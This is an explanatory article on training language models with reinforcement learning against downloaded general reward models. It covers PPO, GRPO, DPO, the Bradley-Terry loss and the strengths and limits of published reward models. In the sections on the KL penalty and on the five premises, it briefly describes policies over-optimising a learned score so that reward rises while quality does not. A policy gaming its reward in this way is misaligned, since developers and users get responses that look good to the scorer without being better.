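# General reward models trained on human preferences as rewards for reinforcement learning in open-ended tasks

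## Training a language model on a learned score

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a *prompt*, such as a question or an instruction, it writes a *response* one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one, so the same prompt can lead to many different responses. Developers first train the model to predict text from the internet and then to imitate good example answers. Afterwards they usually add reinforcement learning. The model, now called the *policy*, writes responses, and each response gets a number called the *reward*. Training then makes the kind of response that got a high reward more likely.

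For many tasks, the reward comes from a second language model, called a *reward model*, which reads a prompt and a response and returns a score meant to reflect how good the response is. Developers train it on choices between pairs of answers. Many reward models are free to download, and developers use them without modification to train policies on advice, explanation and creative writing. Whether a policy should maximise this score is an open question, and the answer depends largely on how training uses it.

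### Rewards that a program can check

In reinforcement learning, the reward defines the task. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the environment determines what an agent can do and what happens next, while the designer has to turn a loosely defined goal into a numerical reward.

Mathematical answers are easy to check. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) defines the reward as 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 if it does not. For code, a developer can run the program against unit tests, which are small checks that a given input produces the right output. A reward that a rule or program computes like this is called a *verifiable reward*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the phrase "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" to the work of Lambert's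 team on the Tülu 3 models in autumn 2024. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 then made the method famous. A sloppy test can pass a faulty program, but the developer can find and fix the test.

A program can count the meals in a week's dinner plan for a family of four and perhaps add up the prices, but it cannot tell whether the children would eat any of it. There is also no answer key, because thousands of different plans would do. Bhaskar and colleagues give meal plans and essay outlines as examples of such *open-ended tasks*, and a short story is even harder to judge by rules. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difficulty to qualities like coherence and fluency, which are hard to capture in discrete rules.

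An older workaround was to count the words a response shares with a reference text, as the metric ROUGE does. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tried optimising summaries for ROUGE and for a learned reward, and found that people preferred the summaries optimised for the learned reward. This suggests that a learned score can be a better target than a crude rule where no good rule exists, but it doesn't show that the score is a good target in its own right.

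### The loop and its penalty

Training on a learned score repeats a short cycle:

1. Take a batch of prompts and let the current policy write one or more responses to each.
2. Run the reward model on every prompt and response, and record the scores.
3. Adjust the policy's parameters so that the tokens of responses that scored better than expected become more probable, and the tokens of those that scored worse become less so.
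4. Charge the policy for moving away from the model it started as, then begin again with fresh responses.

The loop needs prompts but no model answers. Bhaskar and colleagues ran it on about 7,500 prompts drawn largely from real conversations with chatbots.

The policy receives one reward for the whole response, after the response is complete. A 500-word essay gets a single number, which doesn't show which paragraphs raised or lowered it. The policy can learn only over many samples, as the features that high-scoring responses share become more probable, whether or not the developer wanted them.

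Written out, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here *x* is a prompt from the collection *D*, *y* is a response from the policy π, and *r* is the reward model's score. The second term is a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of the reference model π<sub>ref</sub>, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. Many implementations subtract β log(π(y|x)/π<sub>ref</sub>(y|x)) from the score of each response. If the policy is a hundred times more likely than the reference to write a response, the logarithm is about 4.6, and with β at 0.1 the penalty lowers the response's score by 0.46.

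Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) give several reasons for the penalty in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. It keeps the policy's output varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model is valid. It also helped define the task in their experiments: they asked people to judge only the style of a passage and relied on the penalty to keep it coherent. They warn that without the penalty, a policy rewarded for positive sentiment would drift into incoherent text.

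How much β matters is clearer from the solution to the objective, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The optimal policy is the starting model with each response's probability reweighted by the exponential of its score divided by β. If the starting model is equally likely to write two responses and one scores a point higher, the optimal policy makes the higher-scoring one about 7 times as likely as the other when β is 0.5, and about 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.1. Real training only approximates this policy, but errors in the score are harmful because an undeserved point raises a response's relative probability as much as a deserved one.

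Many recent training runs leave the penalty out. Lambert reports that it has become less common with the move to verifiable rewards, and *AgentMath* (2025), a recipe for teaching models to solve maths problems with tools, omits it to encourage exploration. Omitting it is not safe with a learned score. A rule that matches answers stays correct however far the policy drifts, but a reward model has learned from a limited range of text, and outside that range its score can keep rising after quality has stopped improving (over-optimisation).

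Updating the reward model during training is another protection. Ziegler and colleagues repeatedly collected new human judgements on the policy's latest outputs and refitted the reward model to them. For summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time over one whose reward model had learned only from the original model's outputs. The updates made no difference for simple changes of style. A developer who uses an off-the-shelf reward model without training it further on the policy's own responses loses this protection.

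### PPO and GRPO

Step 3 of the loop depends on whether a response scored "better than expected". The *advantage* is the reward minus the expected reward. Training raises a token's probability when its advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative. The two best-known algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the expected reward.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind the early work on language models, trains an additional network to predict, at every token, the reward still to come. It also limits the size of each step. Let ρ be a token's probability under the policy now, divided by its probability when the response was sampled, and *A* its advantage. PPO maximises

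$$\min\big(\rho A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" cuts ρ off at the two limits. With ε at 0.2, a token with a positive advantage gets no further push once it is 20% likelier than at sampling, until the policy writes new responses. This limit differs from the KL penalty. Clipping restrains a single update, and a policy can still travel a long way in many small steps; the penalty applies to the total distance from the start.

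PPO's additional network is typically about as large as the policy, and it has to learn a prediction for every token from a reward that comes only at the last one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did away with it. The paper's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of responses to the same prompt and takes their average score as the expectation. The advantage of response *i* is

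$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the policy writes four meal plans and the reward model scores them 1, 2, 3 and 6. The mean is 3. The squared distances from it are 4, 1, 0 and 9, which average 3.5, so the standard deviation is 1.87.

| Meal plan | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −2 | −1.07 |
| B | 2 | −1 | −0.53 |
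| C | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 3 | 1.60 |

Every token of plan D now gets an advantage of 1.60, including those in its weakest sentence. Plan C gets an advantage of 0, however good it may be, because its score was average for the group. Scores of 1.01, 1.02, 1.03 and 1.06 would have produced the same four advantages. GRPO thus discards the absolute level of the scores and the overall size of the gaps between them, but keeps their order and the relative sizes of the gaps. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that skips the division and would use −2, −1, 0 and 3 for the original scores. This stops prompts with nearly uniform scores from counting as much as prompts where the responses differ more.

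*DeepSeekMath* argues that comparing responses within a group suits reward models, because they are also trained on comparisons between answers to the same question. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the reward model can rank several responses from one policy, which may be very similar. Group size also matters, because the average score of a small group varies more by chance. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question, while Li and colleagues, who trained on open-ended questions with far less hardware, used four.

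### Two other uses of the score

In *best-of-N*, the model writes N responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. With the four meal plans above, that is plan D. Best-of-N doesn't train the model, so it can only select a response the model could already write, and the model has to write N responses for every request. A developer can also fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring responses, which makes part of the gain permanent. Lambert calls this rejection sampling and considers it the most basic way of training with a reward model.

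Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues devised, drops the reward model from the training step. They start from the formula for the ideal policy and turn it round, so that it expresses the reward through the probabilities of the policy and the reference model. They then assume that the chance of one response being preferred depends only on the difference between two rewards (the Bradley-Terry model), and the one term that nobody can compute cancels out. What remains is a loss on pairs, with a chosen response *y<sub>c</sub>* and a rejected response *y<sub>r</sub>*:

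$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Minimising the loss makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, with the strongest effect on pairs the policy still ranks in the wrong order. The original form of DPO trains on a fixed set of human choices and samples nothing during training. Developers can also use a reward model to label pairs. They sample several responses, score them, and pair a high-scoring response with a low-scoring one. Bhaskar and colleagues ran DPO on pairs sampled from the policy itself, alongside PPO and GRPO. This differs from using the score directly as a reward, because a pair records only which response won. The pair of plans D and A would be the same if D had scored 4 instead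 of 6. Success with DPO on such pairs is therefore evidence that the reward model can tell good sampled responses from bad ones, but only weaker evidence that it is safe to train a policy to raise its score for thousands of steps.

### From Atari to downloaded reward models

The method began outside language, with Atari games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, and fitted a reward to their choices. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a backflip. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. After 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original's 86% of the time, but its summaries mostly copied whole sentences, perhaps because some labellers checked for copying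 as a quick test of accuracy. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose summaries people preferred to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated examples. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the task from summaries to whatever OpenAI's customers typed in. They hired 40 contractors, trained a reward model on 33,000 prompts and ran PPO on 31,000. Labellers preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. ChatGPT was trained in nearly the same way. Each of these teams built a reward model for its own policy, mostly from comparisons of its own models' outputs. Later teams began to use reward models that others had published. In 2025 Bhaskar and colleagues used one from the Skywork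 series, citing its strong benchmark results, and Li and colleagues used another, GRM-LLaMA-3B, as one of the GRPO rewards they compared for long-form answers.

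## What a general reward model is, and the argument for training on one

A *general reward model* gives a score to a single response, without comparing it to another. It accepts any prompt, from a request for a wedding toast to a question about tax. It learns to score from preferences, which are pairs of responses to the same prompt, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Bhaskar et al. and Li et al. both trained policies with this kind of model.

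A general reward model takes any prompt in the sense that its developers intended it to. Any reward model returns a number for whatever text it receives, including a poem in a language that hardly appears in its training data, and the number doesn't show whether the model can judge such a poem. The architecture doesn't determine whether a model is general either. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) fits small language models to pairs of tutors' replies to a pupil's mistake, using the same training loss as most general reward models, and only the data make the result specific to one task.

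A developer uses a reward model *off the shelf* when they leave it as downloaded, with no further training on the policy's own responses or on the task. The term describes how a model is used, so the model need not be general. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) uses published Skywork models, which are general, as fixed reward functions. *PoEM* (2026), which tries to predict the results of reinforcement learning, takes its rewards from a mix of published models, including AceMath-7B-RM, which was built only for mathematics. OpenAI's reward model for InstructGPT was general but not off the shelf, because OpenAI had trained it on outputs of its own models. The 70-billion-parameter reward models in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) are neither general nor off the shelf, because the team trained them to judge conversations with one product's chatbot characters.

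### Other signals that can serve as a reward

Several other signals do a similar job, and papers often use the names loosely.

| Signal | What it needs | What it returns | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reward model | Any prompt and one response | One score | A score of 4.2 for a cover letter |
| Task-specific reward model | A prompt of one kind and one response | One score | A score for a tutor's reply to a wrong sum |
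| Verifier | A response and a rule, test or known answer | Usually pass or fail | A program that runs unit tests on code |
| Reference metric | A response and a model answer | A degree of similarity | ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference |
| LLM judge | Instructions, a prompt and one or more responses | A grade or a choice | GPT-4o, prompted to mark an essay from 1 to 5 |
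| Generative reward model | A prompt and one or more responses | A written assessment, then scores or a winner | A critique of a poem that ends in "7 out of 10" |
| Process reward model | A prompt and a solution in steps | A score for every step | A mark for each line of an algebra solution |
| DPO's implicit reward | A prompt, a response and two language models | A score computed from their probabilities | How much likelier a DPO-trained chatbot is than its starting model to write the response |

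Generative reward models and LLM judges take the same kinds of input and produce the same kinds of output, but a generative reward model has been trained to grade, while an LLM judge is a general-purpose model prompted to do so.

DPO's implicit reward comes closest to meeting the definition. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, write it as

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

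Here *Z(x)* cancels out when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Any model trained with DPO can therefore rank responses to any prompt, if its starting model is also available. The benchmark *RMGAP* (2026) still lists such models separately as "implicit" reward models, beside scalar and generative ones. That seems right, because their developers trained them to write, and their ability to score responses is a by-product. They also score responses less well. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues found that DPO models did poorly on older test sets of human preferences.

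### Borderline models

ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter model, scores a response by weighting its predicted ratings on 19 objectives, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) first trained a layer to predict absolute ratings, because chosen-and-rejected labels lose information. Two responses rated 1 and 5 get the same label as two rated 2 and 3. They then trained a second network, the gate, on preference pairs. The gate takes only the prompt as input and gives each objective a weight, with the weights adding up to 1.

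With just two objectives, for example, a response might rate 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety. For a maths question, the gate might assign weights of 0.9 and 0.1, which gives a score of 0.76. For a question about mixing household chemicals, it might assign 0.2 and 0.8, and the same ratings would give 0.48. ArmoRM counts as a general reward model because it still gives the user one number for any prompt, and preferences determined how the ratings are combined. A single one of its 19 outputs doesn't count, because it predicts a rating. *PoEM* uses two of these outputs individually, for helpfulness and safety.

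An AI system can also do the choosing. Preference data is "often based on LLM judges", according to *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026). For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered about a million pairs with the help of human annotators, then expanded the set to 26 million with no further human labelling. A model trained on such pairs still meets the definition, which concerns the form of the data (a choice between two responses). But whether its score reflects what people like then also depends on the AI labeller.

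Generative models trained on preference pairs are harder to classify. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, built DeepSeek-GRM, which writes principles for judging responses to a request, uses them to criticise each response, and then scores each from 1 to 10 in whole numbers. In training, it received a reward of 1 if it gave its highest score to the response marked best in the data, and −1 otherwise. It can rate a single response to any prompt, and it learned from preferences. However, it samples a new critique before each score, so the same response may get a 6 on one run and an 8 on the next. Liu, Wang and colleagues exploit this variation by adding up the scores from up to 32 runs. DeepSeek-GRM arguably has all three properties, but its computing needs and errors differ substantially from those of a model that outputs a number directly.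 It is therefore more useful to treat generative reward models as a competing approach.

RIGHTDIFF (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is clearly not a general reward model, because it never scores a single response. It was trained to list the differences between two responses, turn the important ones into criteria and name a winner. Ranking a GRPO group of 64 responses by comparing every pair would take 2,016 comparisons, while a general reward model would produce 64 scores.

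### "GRM" and "Lambert et al. (2024)"

Li and colleagues cite Lambert et al. (2024) for "general reward models (GRM)", and other papers use the citation in a similar way. *RewardBench: Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, the paper they cite, presents a benchmark and a leaderboard rather than a model of that name. The team evaluated over 80 models, most of them by other developers. The Allen Institute for AI announced *RewardBench* as the first benchmark and leaderboard for reward models. Some papers date it to 2025, when it came out in a conference volume.

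Lambert was also first author of the 2024 report on Tülu 3, the institute's family of open language models. *RMGAP* cites "Lambert et al., 2024" for a reward model from that project, Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the same citation for the project's collection of 273,000 preference pairs. Readers therefore need the reference list to tell whether the citation refers to a benchmark, a reward model or a dataset.

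The abbreviation "GRM" also has several meanings. In DeepSeek-GRM it stands for "generative reward model", and in GRM-LLaMA-3B, the model Li and colleagues used, it stands for "generalizable reward model".

### Models available for download

*REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 100 reward models, but the best known belong to a few families. In the table, B stands for billions of parameters, and the base model is the language model the developers adapted.

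| Family | Developer | Sizes | Base model | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | RLHFlow | 8B | Llama 3 | Weighted sum of 19 objectives |
| GRM | Yang and colleagues | 2B, 3B, 8B | Gemma 2, Llama 3.2, Llama 3 | Single score |
| Skywork-Reward | Skywork AI | 8B, 27B | Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 | Single score |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Skywork AI | 0.6B to 8B | Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | Single score |
| QRM | Dorka | 8B, 27B | Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 | Spread of likely scores, reduced to one |
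| INF-ORM | INF Tech | 70B | Llama 3.1 | Single score |
| Ai2 models | Allen Institute for AI | 7B, 8B, 70B | OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3 | Single score |
| Nemotron | NVIDIA | 70B, 340B | Llama 3.1, Nemotron-4 | Single score (70B); several attributes (340B) |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra GenRM | NVIDIA | 550B | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Generative |

Skywork-Reward-V2 still led single-score models on benchmarks in late 2026, more than a year after its release. *Patterning in Practice* (September 2026) lists scores for published models on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model judges substance rather than style. The 8B Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 scores 92.8, and an experimental version of it scores 96.0. INF-ORM, the best single-score model from another developer in Liu, Zeng and colleagues' comparison, scores 75.4. *Skill-RM* (June 2026) reports an average over three benchmarks of 85.6 for the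 8B model and 74.0 for INF-ORM, which is almost nine times as large.

In November, Chen, Huang and colleagues reported that RIGHTDIFF surpassed all open-source reward models, with an average of 81.1 on RewardBench and RM-Bench. But their comparison includes only four single-score models, the strongest of which is ArmoRM. Liu, Zeng and colleagues reported scores of 96.4 and 92.8 for their 8B model on those two benchmarks, an average of 94.6.

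The most popular reward model is not necessarily the leading one. Of the five that *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examined, developers had downloaded the first-generation Skywork 8B most often. NVIDIA has moved to a generative design for its own training, and in June 2026 it released the reward model used to train Nemotron 3 Ultra. According to the model card (NVIDIA, 2026), this reward model reads two candidate responses together and returns a helpfulness score for each, plus a ranking score.

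These reward models are less varied than their number suggests. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or were trained on highly similar data. INF-ORM and GRM-LLaMA-3B were each trained on a version of the 80,000 pairs used for the first Skywork models. *AdaJudge* (2026) notes that URM, an 8B model, was built on an already trained Skywork model. If three of these models give an essay a high score, they may all be making the same mistake.

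A developer also can't swap one reward model for another without adjusting the training, because their scores can be on very different scales. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying how reward models work inside, measured typical score gaps between the two responses in a pair of 4 to 10 for a Skywork model and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM. Under the ideal policy from the previous section, with β at 0.1, a gap of 0.05 multiplies the initial ratio of the better response's probability to the worse one's by about 1.6. A gap of 5 multiplies that ratio by e<sup>50</sup>, so the worse response in effect disappears. Rescaling the scores solves this. GRPO rescales the advantages automatically when it divides by the standard deviation, but this doesn't rescale a penalty that the developer adds separately.

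### The argument in five premises

Developers seldom spell out why they train on a downloaded score. The reasoning can be put like this:

1. The score records what people prefer.
2. It ranks responses correctly on prompts, and from models, that the reward model never saw.
3. It separates the policy's own responses enough to teach the policy something.
4. Raising the score keeps raising quality.
5. No better signal is available at similar cost.

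So a developer with an open-ended task should train the policy to maximise the score. The claims about the score are reasons to expect that training will improve the policy, and the claim about cost is a reason to choose this reward over another. The premises are largely independent, so evidence for one may not support the others. A high benchmark result, the usual reason for picking a reward model, is mainly evidence for the claim about ranking.

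The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the score as representing whatever aspects of a response the annotator or feedback system was using, on the responses it was shown. This is more cautious than saying that the score records what people prefer. If annotators favoured a confident tone, responses with that tone will score higher. The argument also assumes that preference is a good guide to quality. Someone may prefer the clearer of two answers about a tax deadline without knowing that its date is wrong.

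A reward model's ability to rank unfamiliar material correctly matters most when it is used off the shelf, without being adapted to the task. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* shows how a leading model can fail. People compared two responses from chatbots that keep notes about a user, one that drew on the notes and one that did not. They preferred the response with the notes in 45.0% of 291 comparisons. Skywork's 8B second-generation model, given the same notes, picked it in 81.1%. The model agreed with people 52.9% of the time, slightly less than a rule that always picks the response without notes (55.0%). With so few comparisons, that small difference could be chance, but the model's preference for using the notes is far too large to be. When the researchers removed the notes from the model's input, it picked the response that used them only 19.6% of the time. This is one narrow task, and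 a new one for reward models, but developers would want a general model to work on new tasks.

A reward model can score well on a benchmark and still fail to distinguish between the policy's own responses. Benchmarks often pair a good answer with one that has a definite flaw, or a strong model's answer with a weak model's. In training, the reward model has to compare several responses from the same policy to the same prompt, which may differ only in their wording. If their scores are almost equal, or differ mostly by noise, the policy has little to learn from.

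The claim that raising the score keeps raising quality is the most demanding of the five, because it concerns responses that don't exist until training produces them. Accuracy on existing responses is only limited evidence for it. For example, a reward model could order 99 of 100 responses to a prompt perfectly but give the worst one the highest score. It would get only 99 of the 4,950 pairs wrong, for an accuracy of 98%. Yet best-of-100 would return the worst response every time, and reinforcement learning would make that response more and more probable. Best-of-4 would return it only 4% of the time. How far a developer can trust the score therefore depends on how strongly the method selects for high scores, and a developer who stops training early needs a weaker version of this premise than one who trains to the limit.

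A general reward model takes much less compute than a model of the same size that writes out its reasoning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that general reward models produce a score in a single forward pass, reading the text once and generating none, and that they range from 350 million to 70 billion parameters. A GRPO run over 7,500 prompts with 64 responses to each needs 480,000 scores. If a generative model wrote 500 tokens before each verdict, that would be 240 million tokens, and taking 32 votes per response would raise the total to nearly 8 billion.

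It is less clear whether a better signal is available for the same resources. Wang, He and colleagues, and Liu, Zeng and colleagues, both defend learned reward models by pointing to the limits of rules and answer keys. Those limits are an argument against verifiers, but they don't show whether a single learned score beats an LLM judge, a checklist or a comparison with a good reference answer. Li and colleagues consider even general reward models too slow and compute-intensive for GRPO on modest hardware. Their alternative has only 150 million parameters, but it needs a reference answer for every prompt. This adds almost no cost for a developer who already has the answers, but commissioning thousands of them could cost more than the rest of the training.

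## How choices between two answers become a score

A general reward model is trained on many thousands of preference pairs, which contain no scores, and learns to give a number to any single response. To build one, developers change the last layer of a language model and assume a formula that connects choices to scores.

### Replacing the output layer

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, which produce a list of numbers at every token, the *hidden state*. In an 8-billion-parameter model the list typically has about 4,000 entries. The output layer converts it into one number for each token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them, and these become the probabilities of the next token. To build a reward model, developers remove this layer and attach a much smaller one, the *reward head*, which returns a single number:

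$$r(x,y)=w\cdot h(x,y)+b$$

Here *h(x,y)* is the hidden state after the model has read the prompt *x* and the response *y*, *w* is a list of weights of the same length as *h*, and *b* is a constant. The head multiplies each entry of *h* by its weight and adds up the results. Implementations usually take *h* from the last real token of the response, as Lambert explains. The model reads from left to right, so the hidden state at any earlier token reflects only part of the text.

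The reward head starts with random weights, while the rest of the network usually starts as a model that can already follow instructions. Training normally changes both. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained only the head of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 400,000 preference pairs. It reached 63.8% accuracy on new pairs from the same source, compared with 72.1% when training also adjusted the rest of the network. So even if a model can write good answers, a new head can't simply read a measure of quality off it.

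### The Bradley-Terry formula and its loss

In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model for ranking items from paired comparisons, which statisticians have since applied to sports teams. For two responses to the same prompt, with scores *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub>, it gives

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}=\sigma(r_1-r_2)$$

*P* is the probability that a person who reads the prompt prefers the first response, and the symbol ≻ means "beats". The exponential *e*<sup>r</sup> turns any score into a positive number, and each response's chance of winning is its exponential divided by the sum of both. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by *e*<sup>r₁</sup> shows that *P* depends only on the difference between the scores. The function σ also appears in the DPO loss.

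Suppose two responses score 2.0 and 0.5. The gap is 1.5, *e*<sup>−1.5</sup> is 0.22, and 1 divided by 1.22 is 0.82, so the model predicts that the first response will win 82% of the time. Equal scores would give 50%, and a gap of 3 would give 95%.

The training loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made:

$$L=-\log\sigma(r_c-r_r)$$

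where *r<sub>c</sub>* is the score of the chosen response and *r<sub>r</sub>* the score of the rejected one. If the person in the example chose the first response, the loss is −log 0.82, or 0.20. If they chose the second, it is −log 0.18, or 1.70. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the average loss over all pairs.

The derivative of the loss gives the direction and strength of each adjustment. Raising the chosen answer's score or lowering the rejected answer's score reduces the loss at the same rate, 1 − σ(*r<sub>c</sub>* − *r<sub>r</sub>*), which is the model's predicted probability that the rejected answer would be chosen.

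| The person chose | Loss | First response (score 2.0) | Second response (score 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first | 0.20 | Pushed up, strength 0.18 | Pushed down, strength 0.18 |
| The second | 1.70 | Pushed down, strength 0.82 | Pushed up, strength 0.82 |

A choice that contradicts the model's prediction therefore moves these scores about four and a half times as hard as one that confirms it.

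If 100 people compared the two responses and 70 chose the first, the pushes would balance at a gap of 0.85, where σ gives 70%. So the gap measures how reliably people pick one response over the other. It doesn't directly measure how much better the preferred response is.

Most training sets have only one label per pair, so the loss on a pair keeps falling as the gap between its two scores grows, and only the other pairs limit that gap. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots that uses the same formula. The Arena had over 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models, or more than 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, each response usually appears only once, so *N* responses come with *N*/2 comparisons, which is far too few to estimate a separate score for each response.

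Training works anyway because the network computes every score from the text with the same parameters. When training changes the score of one cover letter, it also changes the scores of other letters with similar features. Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, a network trained this way predicts preferences more accurately as the number of comparisons grows, provided that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. But even the score of a response in the training set is mostly a prediction based on other people's choices about other texts.

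### The constant that no pair determines

Take any reward model and add a number *c(x)* to all its scores, where *c(x)* may differ from prompt to prompt but is the same for every response to one prompt. For any pair,

$$\big(r(x,y_1)+c(x)\big)-\big(r(x,y_2)+c(x)\big)=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

Every predicted probability stays the same, and so does the loss, so the two models can't be distinguished using any number of ordinary preference pairs. If a cover letter scores 4.2 and a poem scores 3.1, the training objective gives no basis for concluding that the letter is the better piece of work. The simplest case is the constant *b* in the reward head, which can't be determined from the pairs because it cancels out in every comparison.

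The unit of the scores is not arbitrary in the same way, because doubling all scores would turn the 82% in the example into 95% and change the loss. But gaps can keep growing with further training on one label per comparison, so in practice their size is a poor guide to actual agreement. Taken literally, the gaps of 4 to 10 that *reward-lens* measured for a Skywork model would mean that between 98% and more than 99.99% of choices go the same way.

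GRPO cancels the constant. Adding *c* to all scores in a group raises their mean by *c* and leaves their standard deviation unchanged:

$$\frac{(r_i+c)-(\mathrm{mean}(r)+c)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Best-of-N is also unaffected, because it compares responses to one prompt only.

With PPO, the constant matters during training, even though it doesn't change which policy is best. PPO's additional network has to learn each prompt's typical score. If responses to one prompt score around 10 and responses to another around 0, but the network initially predicts 5 for both, every response to the first prompt looks better than expected, including the bad ones, and every response to the second looks worse. The error fades as the predictions improve, but by then it has already changed the policy. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Pairwise Proximal Policy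 Optimization* that two reward models that differ only by such a constant can produce different PPO updates from the same batch. They propose an algorithm that uses only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. On a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred the new algorithm's answers to PPO's 57.0% of the time. The algorithms also differ in other ways, so this result doesn't isolate the constant's effect.

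Wu and colleagues conclude that nobody should directly compare the scores of responses to different prompts. Developers make such comparisons when they filter training data, for example by keeping the highest-scoring 30% of a large pool. If the constants were pure noise, this filtering would partly select prompts at random.

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) found that the differences between prompts' typical scores are not pure noise. The study used 378 prompts with four responses each, which people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The 30% of responses with the highest raw scores had an average rating between 3.20 and 3.33, depending on the reward model, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then estimated each prompt's typical score from separate responses, subtracted it, and selected again. The average rating of the selected responses fell for all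 six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. It fell most for a second-generation Skywork model, which had learned only from pairs.

A network can learn something useful about how good the responses to a prompt are overall, even though the loss doesn't require it. This is plausibly because the network uses the same parameters for every prompt. If all four responses to a prompt lack the features that win comparisons on other prompts, all four will score low.

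This level is still unreliable. On a second dataset, people's average ratings differed between prompts by little more than chance would produce, yet 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores lay between prompts. A developer who needs to compare across prompts can train on absolute ratings, which determine the constant. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical 1.7-billion-parameter models with and without each prompt's average rating as a target. Adding this target improved the selected responses by 0.12 points. The model without it was slightly more accurate within prompts (76.1% against 75.3%), so a developer relying on the usual accuracy test would have picked the worse filter. Another option is to ask annotators to compare responses to different prompts, which Sun and colleagues favour on theoretical grounds.

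### What the formula assumes about people

Sun and colleagues give conditions under which people's choices would follow the formula. Each response to a prompt must have one true value. Each annotator must perceive that value plus a personal bias, and pick the response with the higher total. The difference between the two biases must follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, with the same spread for every pair of responses. The first response then wins when its lead in true value exceeds the second's lead in bias, which happens with probability σ(lead in true value).

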